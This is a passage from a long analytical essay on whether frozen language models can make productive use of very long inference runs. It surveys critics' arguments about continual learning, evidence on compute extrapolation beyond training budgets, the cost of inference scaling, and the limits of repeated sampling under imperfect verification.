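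Deutsch's critics doubt that speed and memory are minor limits. No human has the unlimited memory of an ideal computer, and a large enough difference in speed or memory could become a difference in kind. One commenter remembered knowing enough arithmetic in kindergarten to have learned every operation of formal logic. The child could have carried out each step of an advanced argument without knowing what any of it was for.

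Patel asked whether the American adults who can't total a bank deposit slip, at least a fifth of all adults there, could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said most of them could, if they first acquired the knowledge and habits of thought of a different culture. So even for a universal explainer, time helps mainly because it allows learning, and a model with frozen weights can learn only within its context window.

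### Learning that lasts

Patel became the best-known advocate of the view that this is not enough. By mid-2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building language model tools for his podcast. He used them to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. A new human editor might have started no better, but would have improved with every correction. Patel had no way to give a model feedback with a lasting effect, and he did not expect developers to fix this within a few years.

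Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, took AI companies' spending as further evidence. The companies were paying suppliers to build environments where models practice using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that if the companies were close to a system that learns as people do, they wouldn't need to train models in these skills one at a time, because the system could learn them on the job.

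A reader had objected to his original essay that models also lost to human programmers who had only three hours, too little time to learn much on the job, so something else must have been holding the models back. That was a good objection in 2025, but it is weaker now. The best models manage about half of the week-long tasks in METR's tests, so the programming tasks they still fail are increasingly long enough for a person to learn on the job.

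Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that can use more computation beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. He objects that language models learn from what people have written and not from the results of their own actions. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

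Sutton and his former student Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it can only be approximate and needs constant updating. If they are right, three months of thinking without acting would add little, and a frozen model's picture of the world would become more outdated as it ran.

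The main technical obstacle to learning all the time is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it acquires new ones. Sutton considers it "totally curable". The cure would build on continual backprop, a training method that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network so that it stays able to learn. He told Patel in 2025 that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, which implies that Vinge's dog already has most of what human intelligence requires.

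Models also learn from text in their context window, which sometimes changes their behavior dramatically. The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this kind of learning probably just recombines concepts the model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones. When the post appeared, no leading model could learn by updating its weights while in use. Experiments are needed to find out how far notes and long context can make up for this.

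### Learning from little

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, made efficient learning the definition of intelligence in 2019. Skill at a task shows little, he argued, because developers can buy skill with more training data or more built-in knowledge. What counts is how little a system needs to become good at something new. In much simplified form, for a system that reaches a given level of skill on a task,

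intelligence = D / (K + E)

where D is how far the task differs from what the system has already met, K is its built-in knowledge and E is its experience with the task. The full definition averages this over many tasks.

Chollet's formula doesn't include running time, so a system that studied five examples for three months would score as well as one that studied them for a minute, if both ended up with the same skill. His definition leaves open whether more time would help. He had long described language models as mostly retrieving memorized patterns. But when OpenAI's o3 did well on the ARC puzzles in December 2024, using a great deal of inference compute, he called it a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, though not AGI. The newest version of ARC, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions.

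In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that if language models disappointed, the most likely reason would be unreliability. By late 2025 he thought the problem was that they generalized far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less successful career than a student who practiced for only 100 hours and had a better feel for the subject. Sutskever had been a leading advocate of scaling, but he now said that the field was returning to an age of research.

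He also agreed with Patel about continual learning, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic and said the company had some evidence for his view.

A learner that needs a million times as much data as a person can still learn if someone supplies the data. Developers train today's models in roughly this way, and the cost is spread over billions of later uses. But during a three-month run the weights don't change, and a new field may offer only a handful of examples. Chollet's formula leaves open whether the model can make up for the missing examples by thinking longer about the few it has.

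### World models and new concepts

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks an intelligent system has to predict the world and not just text. In a design he published in 2022, the system estimates the state of its surroundings and uses an internal model to predict where several courses of action would lead. It then chooses the one whose predicted outcome best meets its objectives. The model predicts abstract features, such as whether a cup will fall, and ignores details such as the exact pattern of the splash.

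A language model can write a plan, but LeCun doubts that it can reliably foresee the plan's consequences. He also argues that its small errors compound as the output gets longer. Researchers can test this claim on long runs. He still holds this position, and he left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that develops world models.

People can enter a field that has no concepts yet, invent some, and build on them over years until they have a new science. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks a closed group of language models couldn't do this, because they have no way to invent useful new concepts and then store them in their own weights.

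One of his arguments concerns imitation. Suppose a program learns a board game by playing against itself and changes its weights after every game. To predict how the program will play after a million games, a frozen model would in practice have to work through those games and the resulting weight updates. The theorems about transformers allow this in principle. But if the model wrote one number per token, a single update to a network with a billion weights would take a billion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as the 90-day run produces.

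A model with a computer could instead write and run ordinary training code, which is far quicker. But then the learning happens in the new network, and the model that wrote the code doesn't change.

One reader of Byrnes's argument became less sure of it after seeing a new AI system that seemed to advance the way human mathematics does, although the system had probably not come up with new concepts. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds "very little evidence" that AI systems can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

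### When a failure shows a missing ability

Critics usually infer that models lack an ability because they fail at a task, and they have often been wrong. In 2023 Goertzel cited letter puzzles that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had given to GPT-3. One puzzle asked what xyz should change to if abc changes to abd. A person could start the alphabet again and answer xya, or use the letter d and answer xyd. GPT-3 answered xye. Goertzel concluded that it couldn't think, and extended his verdict on ChatGPT to every system with the basic design of today's deep networks. But GPT-3 was not a reasoning model, and people also write nonsense when they have to answer before they can think.

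Repeated failure is better evidence than a single failure. If a model fails 1,000 independent attempts in a row, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at most 0.3%. But that limit applies only to attempts of the same length, so 1,000 failures at ten minutes each don't show whether a single month-long attempt would succeed.

More time is useless only if the chance of making progress is negligible, or if progress is lost before the next step can build on it. Patel, Sutton and Byrnes rely mainly on the second possibility, so they can grant that a model has good ideas every day and still expect it to achieve little in three months. This makes their case harder to refute with a single impressive answer, and a long run is the natural way to test it.

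Some specific predictions have already failed. LeCun said in early 2022 that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered that question correctly. Patel once asked Amodei why models that had read so much never connected ideas from different fields to make a discovery, and now says they do this in mathematics.

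Both had at least named something others could check. Anyone who lists missing abilities should also say in advance what would count as having them. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests the game and the history test below, and the other tests follow from the critics' claims.

| Missing ability | Test for a frozen model | What would count as having it |
|---|---|---|
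| Learning on the job | Edit one person's videos for three months, with corrections every day | It improves about as much as a new human editor |
| Learning without forgetting | Work through a long series of changing tasks | It learns the late tasks as quickly as the early ones and can still do the early ones |
| Efficient acquisition of skills | Play a video game it has never seen | It masters the game after about as much play as a person needs |
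| Planning with a world model | Achieve a goal in unfamiliar surroundings where mistakes are costly | Its plans usually work the first time |
| New concepts | Derive general relativity after training only on data from before 1700 | It reaches the theory without hints |

The relativity test is probably too hard. After 1700, physicists needed two more centuries of mathematics and observations, including measurements of Mercury's orbit that didn't fit Newton's theory. A model that failed might have lacked the data rather than the ability to form concepts. A fairer test would give the model the later observations and hold back only the theory.

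In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects that in 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. But his median date for full automation of human work is 2040, so he evidently doesn't regard the video game test as the last obstacle.

### Why critics resist a fixed list

Defenders of language models complain that critics name a new missing ability whenever models acquire the old one. Patel replied in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), under the heading "Goal-post shifting is justified". If he had seen the 2025 models in 2020, he would have expected them to automate half of all knowledge work. He had thought that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning might be enough, but models had since gained all three and still couldn't do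 most jobs. He concluded that there was more to intelligence than he had realized.

Any list of the abilities that make people good at new things is only a guess, so a critic can revise the list and still claim that language models lack something. Intelligence has long been hard to define. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, recalls that the psychologist Edwin Boring defined it in 1923 as whatever intelligence tests test, knowing that this definition was narrow and useful only for discussing the tests. Two AI researchers later collected about 70 expert definitions, and no two quite agreed.

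This is a fair defense against anyone who says a model has reached AGI because it passed a list of tests. But a critic who can always add another test is making a claim that no result could refute. A fixed standard for the finished work avoids this problem, and the t-AGI scale is one because it doesn't specify how a system must outperform the experts. If a frozen model met the one-month standard after a long run, the critics would be wrong about what such work requires, even if the model still lacked other abilities.

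A system could also meet that standard with a very different mix of strengths. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that the first AI to match people at AI research will generalize less well than they do and need more examples, but will make up for this by running more copies and thinking faster. Lacking a human ability therefore matters only where extra copies and speed can't compensate for it.

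Patel has since changed his forecast more than his diagnosis. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason, because he thinks AI research also consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable results. He still says that current models are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, he says, "but it can't be my video editor". He expects AI systems that do AI research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects the resulting systems to have the general ability that today's lack. So his new forecast doesn't imply that running GPT-6 for longer would make it a good video editor.

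Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering behind AI research, and that this will make experiments much easier to run. But he doesn't expect the resulting models to be "dramatically different in nature".

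## The case that training decides how much time a model can use

Brown and the critics agree that three months of inference time would have been wasted on GPT-2, but they disagree about GPT-6. The third view is that a model's ability to use a long run productively comes from training, and that some models have far more of this ability than others. Two models that do equally well after a minute could perform very differently after a day.

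### Compute extrapolation

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, gives the most exact version of this view. Suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task, and a user then allows it a million. The model may gain nothing from the extra tokens, because it has only learned to use 100,000. Or its answers may keep improving at lengths that never occurred in training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. The same distinction applies to other ways a model learns to use compute, such as working with a given number of other agents.

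Measuring extrapolation requires a reference budget. Tillman uses N, the smallest budget per task such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used N or less. The largest budget used in training would be a poor choice, because a single unusual task could set it. Suppose a million training tasks used 10^17 arithmetic operations each and one task used 10^21. That one task accounts for slightly less than 1% of the total compute, so N stays at 10^17. This is sensible, since a model is unlikely to have learned much about long work from one example.

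Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier trend would predict. If f(C) is a curve fitted to the model's performance at budgets up to N, and S(C) is its actual performance at a larger budget C, the slope p is the number for which

S(C) = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

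A slope of 1 means the earlier trend continues, and a slope of 0 means the extra compute adds nothing. Tillman expects the slope to fall as budgets grow far beyond N.

Take the model trained with up to 100,000 tokens, and count compute in tokens for simplicity. Suppose its score on some test rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in tokens, from 20% at 1,000 tokens to 40% at 100,000. What happens after that depends on the ceiling and the slope:

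| Tokens | Time at 50 tokens a second | Slope 1, no ceiling | Slope 0.5, no ceiling | Slope 0.5, ceiling of 20 | No extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (N) | 33 minutes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 million | 5.6 hours | 50% | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| 10 million | 2.3 days | 60% | 50% | 47% | 40% |
| 100 million | 23 days | 70% | 55% | 47% | 40% |
| 389 million | 90 days | 76% | 58% | 47% | 40% |

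With a ceiling of 20, the model would stop improving after about 11 hours. To keep improving for all 90 days, it would need a ceiling of almost 3,900.

Tillman thinks many methods will have ceilings of a thousand to a million times N, or no ceiling. He expects higher ceilings in mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily recognize small improvements, than in work where they are hard to notice.

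### Models that learned to stop early

Tillman says there is pretty good evidence that the earliest reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, could not use more compute than they had used in training. *e3* (2025) describes tests of several other reasoning models from that period with 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times their training budgets, and concludes that they extrapolated poorly.

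In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), researchers added "Wait" or a similar phrase whenever a small model derived from R1 tried to finish. One version of the model got steadily worse the more often they did this. A version trained in a new way held up better for up to six additions, but its performance dipped at eight. The limit was only 2,048 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about long reasoning.

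Better evidence on the cause comes from Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*. They took Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that already wrote long chains of thought, and trained it further on mathematics problems, cutting off every practice answer at a fixed length. They then gave the original and the retrained model the same questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one run with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the scores were:

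| Tokens allowed in the test | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

If N is 8,000 tokens, the retrained model's ceiling is at most about 2. Its score rose by 27.7 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but the next doubling added only 6.1 points, bringing it to 56.5%, so the slope is about 0.2. The same reversal appeared in all 18 main training runs, which covered three small models from different developers.

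The likely reason is that training gave no reward to practice answers that reached the limit unfinished, however promising they were, so the model learned to avoid longer reasoning. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the models retrained with the 8,000-token limit wrote about 6,200 on average, compared with 27,300 for the original. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained a model on easier school problems, which produced fewer unfinished answers. That model gained much less at 8,000 tokens but lost only 6.8 points at 64,000, compared with 22.3 for the model in the table. None of the changes they tried kept both the full gain at short lengths and the original's performance at long ones.

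They also checked whether the retrained models were merely stopping too soon. They deleted the ending of an answer, added "Wait" and had the model continue, up to four times. With 64,000 tokens allowed, this did not raise the AIME score. But the model wrote fewer than 3,000 extra tokens, so the test doesn't show what it would have done with 50,000 extra.

Short answers weren't always a disadvantage. On graduate-level science questions and programming problems, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored within about two points of the original at 64,000 tokens, while writing less than half as much. Many of the original's tokens on these problems apparently had almost no benefit.

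These models are small, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently. But both versions had the same architecture, and someone who tested only the retrained one could easily have concluded that models of this kind can't use more than 16,000 tokens.

### Training for runs longer than the training

The obvious remedy is to allow longer answers in training. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes mathematics experiments that varied the limit on answer length during training. Raising the limit above 256 tokens did not clearly improve accuracy on problems like those in the training set, but accuracy on unfamiliar problems kept rising. This was true even when every model was allowed the same 4,096 tokens in the test. A developer who checked only familiar problems would therefore have set the training limit too low.

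However, developers can't raise the limit to three months. At 50 tokens a second, each practice answer would take 90 days, and the model would learn from it only at the end. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained their models for 300 steps, which would take 74 years if run consecutively with 90-day answers. To work productively for three months, a model would therefore almost certainly have to extrapolate from shorter tasks.

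Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, trained a model with four billion weights to reason for longer than it did in training by working in rounds. After each round, the model summarizes its reasoning in one or two paragraphs, and the next round starts from the problem and that summary. No round is longer than those in training, so the model can work for more rounds without having to continue a text of unfamiliar length.

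The training budget was 16,000 tokens. On problems from a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 40% at that budget to nearly 70% at 512,000 tokens with the weights fixed, so the model could use at least 32 times its training budget. The same rounds also helped without the special training, but less. According to Wu and colleagues, models trained with earlier methods usually stopped improving at three to four times the training budget. But a model can write 512,000 tokens in less than three hours, and a 90-day run would be about 24,000 times the training budget.

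Tillman thinks AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects better management of the context window and larger teams of agents to raise the ceiling further. Outsiders can seldom check how far a model is extrapolating, because they don't know how long its training tasks were. Brown says that GPT-5.5 can work productively for weeks on some benchmarks. That is an enormous extrapolation if OpenAI trained it mainly on tasks that took minutes, but a much smaller one if many of the tasks took days. The customer gets the same model in both cases, but they give different reasons to expect a three-month run to work.

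*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines public benchmark scores for models grouped by the half-year of their release. In every group, the average of the ten best scores levels off at some number of tokens, but on most benchmarks that number has generally increased with newer models. The paper also shows that training can replace inference. On a set of science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations used 111,300 tokens to reach a score that models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million tokens to match, about 14 times as many.

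The leveling-off is weaker evidence than it looks, because the averages compare different models at different budgets, and the models that wrote the most may simply have been inefficient. A more direct comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model, which had nine times as much training compute, gained about five times as much per extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also describes newer models as better at using extra compute, and METR (2026) suggests that they reach some scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any budget.

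### What a straight line costs

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with a chart on which its score on AIME problems rose in a nearly straight line as it used more inference compute. Toby Ord pointed out that the line looked better than it was, because the horizontal axis was logarithmic. On such an axis, each step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. A straight line means

score = a + b · log(compute)

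so every equal gain in the score costs a constant multiple more. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord describes this as a disappointing result, since costs have to grow exponentially for progress to stay steady.

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, but Ord estimated from its markings that going from about 20% to 80% took a hundred times as much compute. Each ten-point gain therefore multiplied the compute by about 2.15. If the run that scored 20% cost 10 cents a question, a score of 50% would cost $1, 70% would cost $4.64 and 80% would cost $10, so the last ten points would add more to the price than the fifty before them.

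Ord's example with real prices is o3, which reached 88% on the ARC puzzles at about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for about $3. OpenAI had trained o3 specifically for these puzzles, so some of its lead over o1 didn't come from compute. Ord estimated that costs were falling about fourfold a year and would take around five years to fall a thousandfold. They have probably fallen faster. Ruiloba Portilla puts the median drop in the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index at 73-fold a year, though the estimates vary widely. At that rate, a thousandfold drop takes less than two years. But most of the drop comes from new models and cheaper hardware, so it doesn't help a frozen model make better use of its time.

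Exponential growth in compute is also typical of brute force, such as repeating an attempt until it succeeds. Ord guessed that o1 did better than that, but noted that the chart couldn't show whether it did, because repeated sampling produces similar straight lines. A steeper line or a higher plateau would be more impressive. He pointed to a METR chart of machine-learning research tasks on which human experts' scores rose more steeply with time than those of 2024 models.

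### How much progress came from longer answers

Ord also estimated how much of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the model he assumed it was built on, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and extended it to the older model's shorter answer length. The gap between the older model's score and the line is the benefit of training when answers are the same length. The rest of the gain comes from moving along the line to longer answers.

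| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares come from Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. They are higher than those in an earlier analysis of the same data. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributed about half of the gain to longer reasoning, but it treated the reasoning model with its thinking switched off as using no extra inference, even though that model's answers were still about twice as long as the older model's.

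Ord's figures come from one pair of models, and he had to guess which model the newer one was built on. The figures also don't mean that the older model needed only more time, because Ord credits reinforcement learning with teaching the newer model to use chains of thought up to 30 times as long.

Later in October 2025, Ord argued that scaling reinforcement learning further had come to require a great deal of compute. He estimated that ten times as much reinforcement learning gives roughly the same gain as three times as much inference, and thought the gains available for little compute were nearly over. Most further progress would then have to come from inference, which he regards as giving a model more time rather than making it more intelligent. Progress has not slowed since then. The longest METR horizons have grown from hours to about a work week, though that doesn't show how much of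 this came from longer inference.

The main objection to Ord's forecast is that inference is not always a recurring cost. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* distinguishes inference for users from inference during training, where the developer uses the outputs to train a model. A developer can give a model a large token budget, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the model to reach them with fewer tokens. The improved model can then solve harder problems with the same budget, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way, by training its network to imitate the moves its search had found.

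Ord had described this loop himself. Outsiders can't see whether AI companies run it at scale, but falling inference prices make it cheaper. It works best where a verifier can reliably reject wrong answers. In the thought experiment, three months of compute might therefore do more good generating training data than making one long attempt, but the result would be a new set of weights.

### Larger tasks and worse returns

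Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks Ord mixes up two reasons for rising costs. A model may use more compute because it is doing a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may use more compute on a task of the same size. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains that raise the model's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task.

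Greenblatt expects each model to go through both regimes. At first, tasks twice as long cost about twice as much, as they do for people. Beyond some length, returns get worse, and on work that is easy to check, doubling the task length might take eight times as much compute. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, a model starts at 5% of that, and its returns worsen after eight hours:

| Task length for a person | Human cost | Model cost | Model cost as a share |
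|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| 8 hours | $800 | $40 | 5% |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $320 | 20% |
| 32 hours | $3,200 | $2,560 | 80% |
| 64 hours | $6,400 | $20,480 | 320% |

At the poorer rate, a thousand times as much compute makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. That could still be worthwhile for an unsolved problem, but it would be a bad way to replace ordinary labor. On other kinds of work, the task length might stop growing. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from new models that extended the first regime, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

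The distinction also changes what Ord's straight lines mean. In METR's formula with b = 1, a model succeeds on 20% of tasks when its horizon is a quarter of their length, and on 80% when its horizon is four times their length. Going from 20% to 80% thus requires a 16-fold increase in the horizon. This takes 16 times as much compute if the horizon grows in proportion to compute, and 4,096 times as much at Greenblatt's poorer rate. Both rates produce a nearly straight line through the middle of a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. A straight line is therefore compatible with returns as good as those of human labor, and its steepness indicates how good the returns are. The hundredfold increase in compute on the o1 chart lies between the two, although METR's formula may not fit competition mathematics.

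Ord replied that in the first regime, METR's data looked even better than Greenblatt supposed. By eye, some models' horizons grew as the fifth power of the money spent, so doubling the budget would make feasible tasks 32 times as long. He agreed that this regime deserved separate treatment. But he found that the curves of successive OpenAI models often crossed, so a newer model could cost more than an older one at the same horizon. The point where models gave the best value and the point where they stopped improving were also sometimes getting more expensive, even per hour of human work replaced.

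Greenblatt answered that these curves show what a model would have finished if someone had stopped it early, not the best it can do at each price. An agent that leaves an essential part until the end, as GPT-5 sometimes did, appears to fail at half its budget and succeed at the full budget, which makes the slope look much too steep. To find the real slope, METR would have to tell the agent its budget in advance and help it do as well as possible within that limit.

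## Whether sampling and checking can make up for a weaker model

The simplest way to use three months of compute is to have a model attempt the same task many times and keep the best result. No attempt has to be longer than those in the model's training, so this avoids the problems with long reasoning. If enough attempts by a weak model were as good as one attempt by a strong one, the ChatGPT of 2022 would already have had much of its successors' ability, and users could have reached it by sampling more. Whether repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model depends on how often it gets a task right and on whether anyone can tell which attempt is right.

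### How many attempts a rare success takes

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The average of this number over a set of tasks is the model's expected coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is correct. When p is small, an even chance of one success takes about 0.693/p attempts. With attempts of 1,000 tokens, at the speed and price assumed for the 90-day run, this comes to:

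| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of one success | Time for one copy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 23 minutes | $1.38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 1.6 days | $139 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 160 days | $13,900 |
| 1 in a trillion | 693 billion | 439,000 years | $13.9 billion |

A thousand copies of the model could make 693,000 attempts in about four hours, so a one-in-a-million success is within reach, but a one-in-a-trillion success is not. Someone who tested the model a few hundred times would almost certainly see only failures in either case.

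A language model that gives every possible text some probability above zero would eventually solve every problem if it had unlimited samples, as Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) accept in *Large Language Monkeys*. People sometimes argue from this that a language model can solve any problem, but the same reasoning applies to the monkeys in the title, who type at random until they produce a great book. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in 10^5000 of writing a particular 1,000-token proof. Even if it did, someone would still have to find the proof among all the texts that look like proofs but contain an error. The argument therefore doesn't show what a model can do unless it comes with an estimate of the probability that a single sample is correct and a way to recognize a correct answer.

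The formula also assumes that attempts don't build on one another, as the steps of a single long run can.

### What repeated sampling achieved

Brown and colleagues had models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each, and repairs to real software up to 250 times. Coverage kept rising over the whole range for almost every model:

| Model | Task | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
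|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Real software repairs | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models | Competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The software result was the most useful, because the projects' own tests could identify the successful repairs. At the time, the best system solved 43% of these tasks in one attempt. Several attempts with a weaker model could also cost less than one attempt with a better model. Five attempts per task with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per task with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

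The 57% for Pythia-160M is harder to interpret. That model has about a thousandth as many weights as a large commercial one, and a mathematics problem counted as solved if any of 10,000 attempts gave the correct final answer. Many of the answers are small whole numbers, so the model could easily guess some of them by luck. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found that more than 90% of it was sound, but a much stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had produced those answers, and the problems were grade-school ones.

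The Pythia models scored zero on programming, which could mean that they lacked the ability or that they would succeed only very rarely. A model that fails a problem 10,000 times could still have a success rate as high as 0.03% on it. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training.

In mathematics, choosing the right answer was much harder than producing it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer to 82.9% of one set of problems within 100 attempts and to 98.4% within 10,000. But when a majority vote or a reward model (a network trained to score answers) picked one answer per problem, the best score rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. In a majority vote, more attempts only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote over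 a thousand attempts will almost certainly pick a wrong answer.

### The limit set by an imperfect check

Suppose a user samples until an answer passes some check and then stops. Each attempt is right with probability p, and the check accepts every right answer. It also accepts a wrong answer with probability f, the false-positive rate. An attempt therefore produces an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is

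p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts, k, doesn't appear in this formula. More sampling makes it more likely that something passes the check, but it doesn't make the thing that passes more likely to be right. With p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, only about 9% of accepted answers are right, however long the user samples. With the same p, other checks give:

| False-positive rate f | Average attempts until one passes | Accepted answers that are right |
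|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 91 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 909 | 91% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

Sampling and checking works well only if the check accepts wrong answers less often than the model produces right ones. A check that passes 1% of wrong answers is good enough for a model that succeeds half the time, since 99% of what it accepts will be right, but it is nearly useless for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Mathematicians who use a proof checker avoid this limit because its false-positive rate is practically zero, but most work has no comparable check.

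In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much imperfect checks matter for short programming tasks, using two older benchmarks with a few tests per task. They accepted programs that passed those tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs were right. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down to a whole number, and the program passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

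The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For some weak models, a program that had passed the tests was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could match GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 87% of the time on the easier 58% of tasks and 13% of the time on the rest, and that a quarter of its wrong programs passed the tests. At these rates, the formula gives an accuracy with unlimited sampling of 96% on the easier tasks and 37% on the harder ones, which would raise the model's overall accuracy from about 56% to about 72%.

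When wrong programs do damage, extra attempts can do more harm than good even if they are free. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and subtracted four for a wrong program that passed the tests. For all four models in this comparison, the best policy was to give up after at most five attempts. By then a model has usually solved the easy tasks, and programs that pass the tests on the hard ones are increasingly likely to be wrong. When the penalty for errors was small, the best number of attempts was much higher for some models.

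Better tests would lower f, and so would combining several tests whose mistakes are independent. If two independent tests each pass 1% of wrong answers, only 0.01% pass both, which would raise the 9% to 91%. But tests often make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that using more language models as judges can increase the chance that they accept a wrong answer if they share blind spots.

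The same paper finds that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often, which seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. Both findings can be true if a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but its mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass the check, while a strong model is right 60% of the time and 20% of its wrong answers pass. If every right answer passes, 88% of the strong model's accepted answers are right, compared with 53% of the weak model's.

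### Small models against larger ones

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim in favor of weak models in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters*, which is that extra inference can let a model beat one with about 14 times as many weights. They gave PaLM 2-S*, a small Google model, extra compute on competition mathematics and compared it with the larger model, which answered once.

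The comparison gave the small and large models the same total compute, including training. The small model took less compute to train, so it could use the difference on inference. How much it could use per question depended on how heavily people would use the model. If they generated 8% as many tokens as the model had seen in training, the small model could use about 258 times its normal inference compute on each question. If they generated 11 times as many tokens as it had seen in training, the extra compute was spread over far more questions, and the small model could use only about 16 times its normal amount on each.

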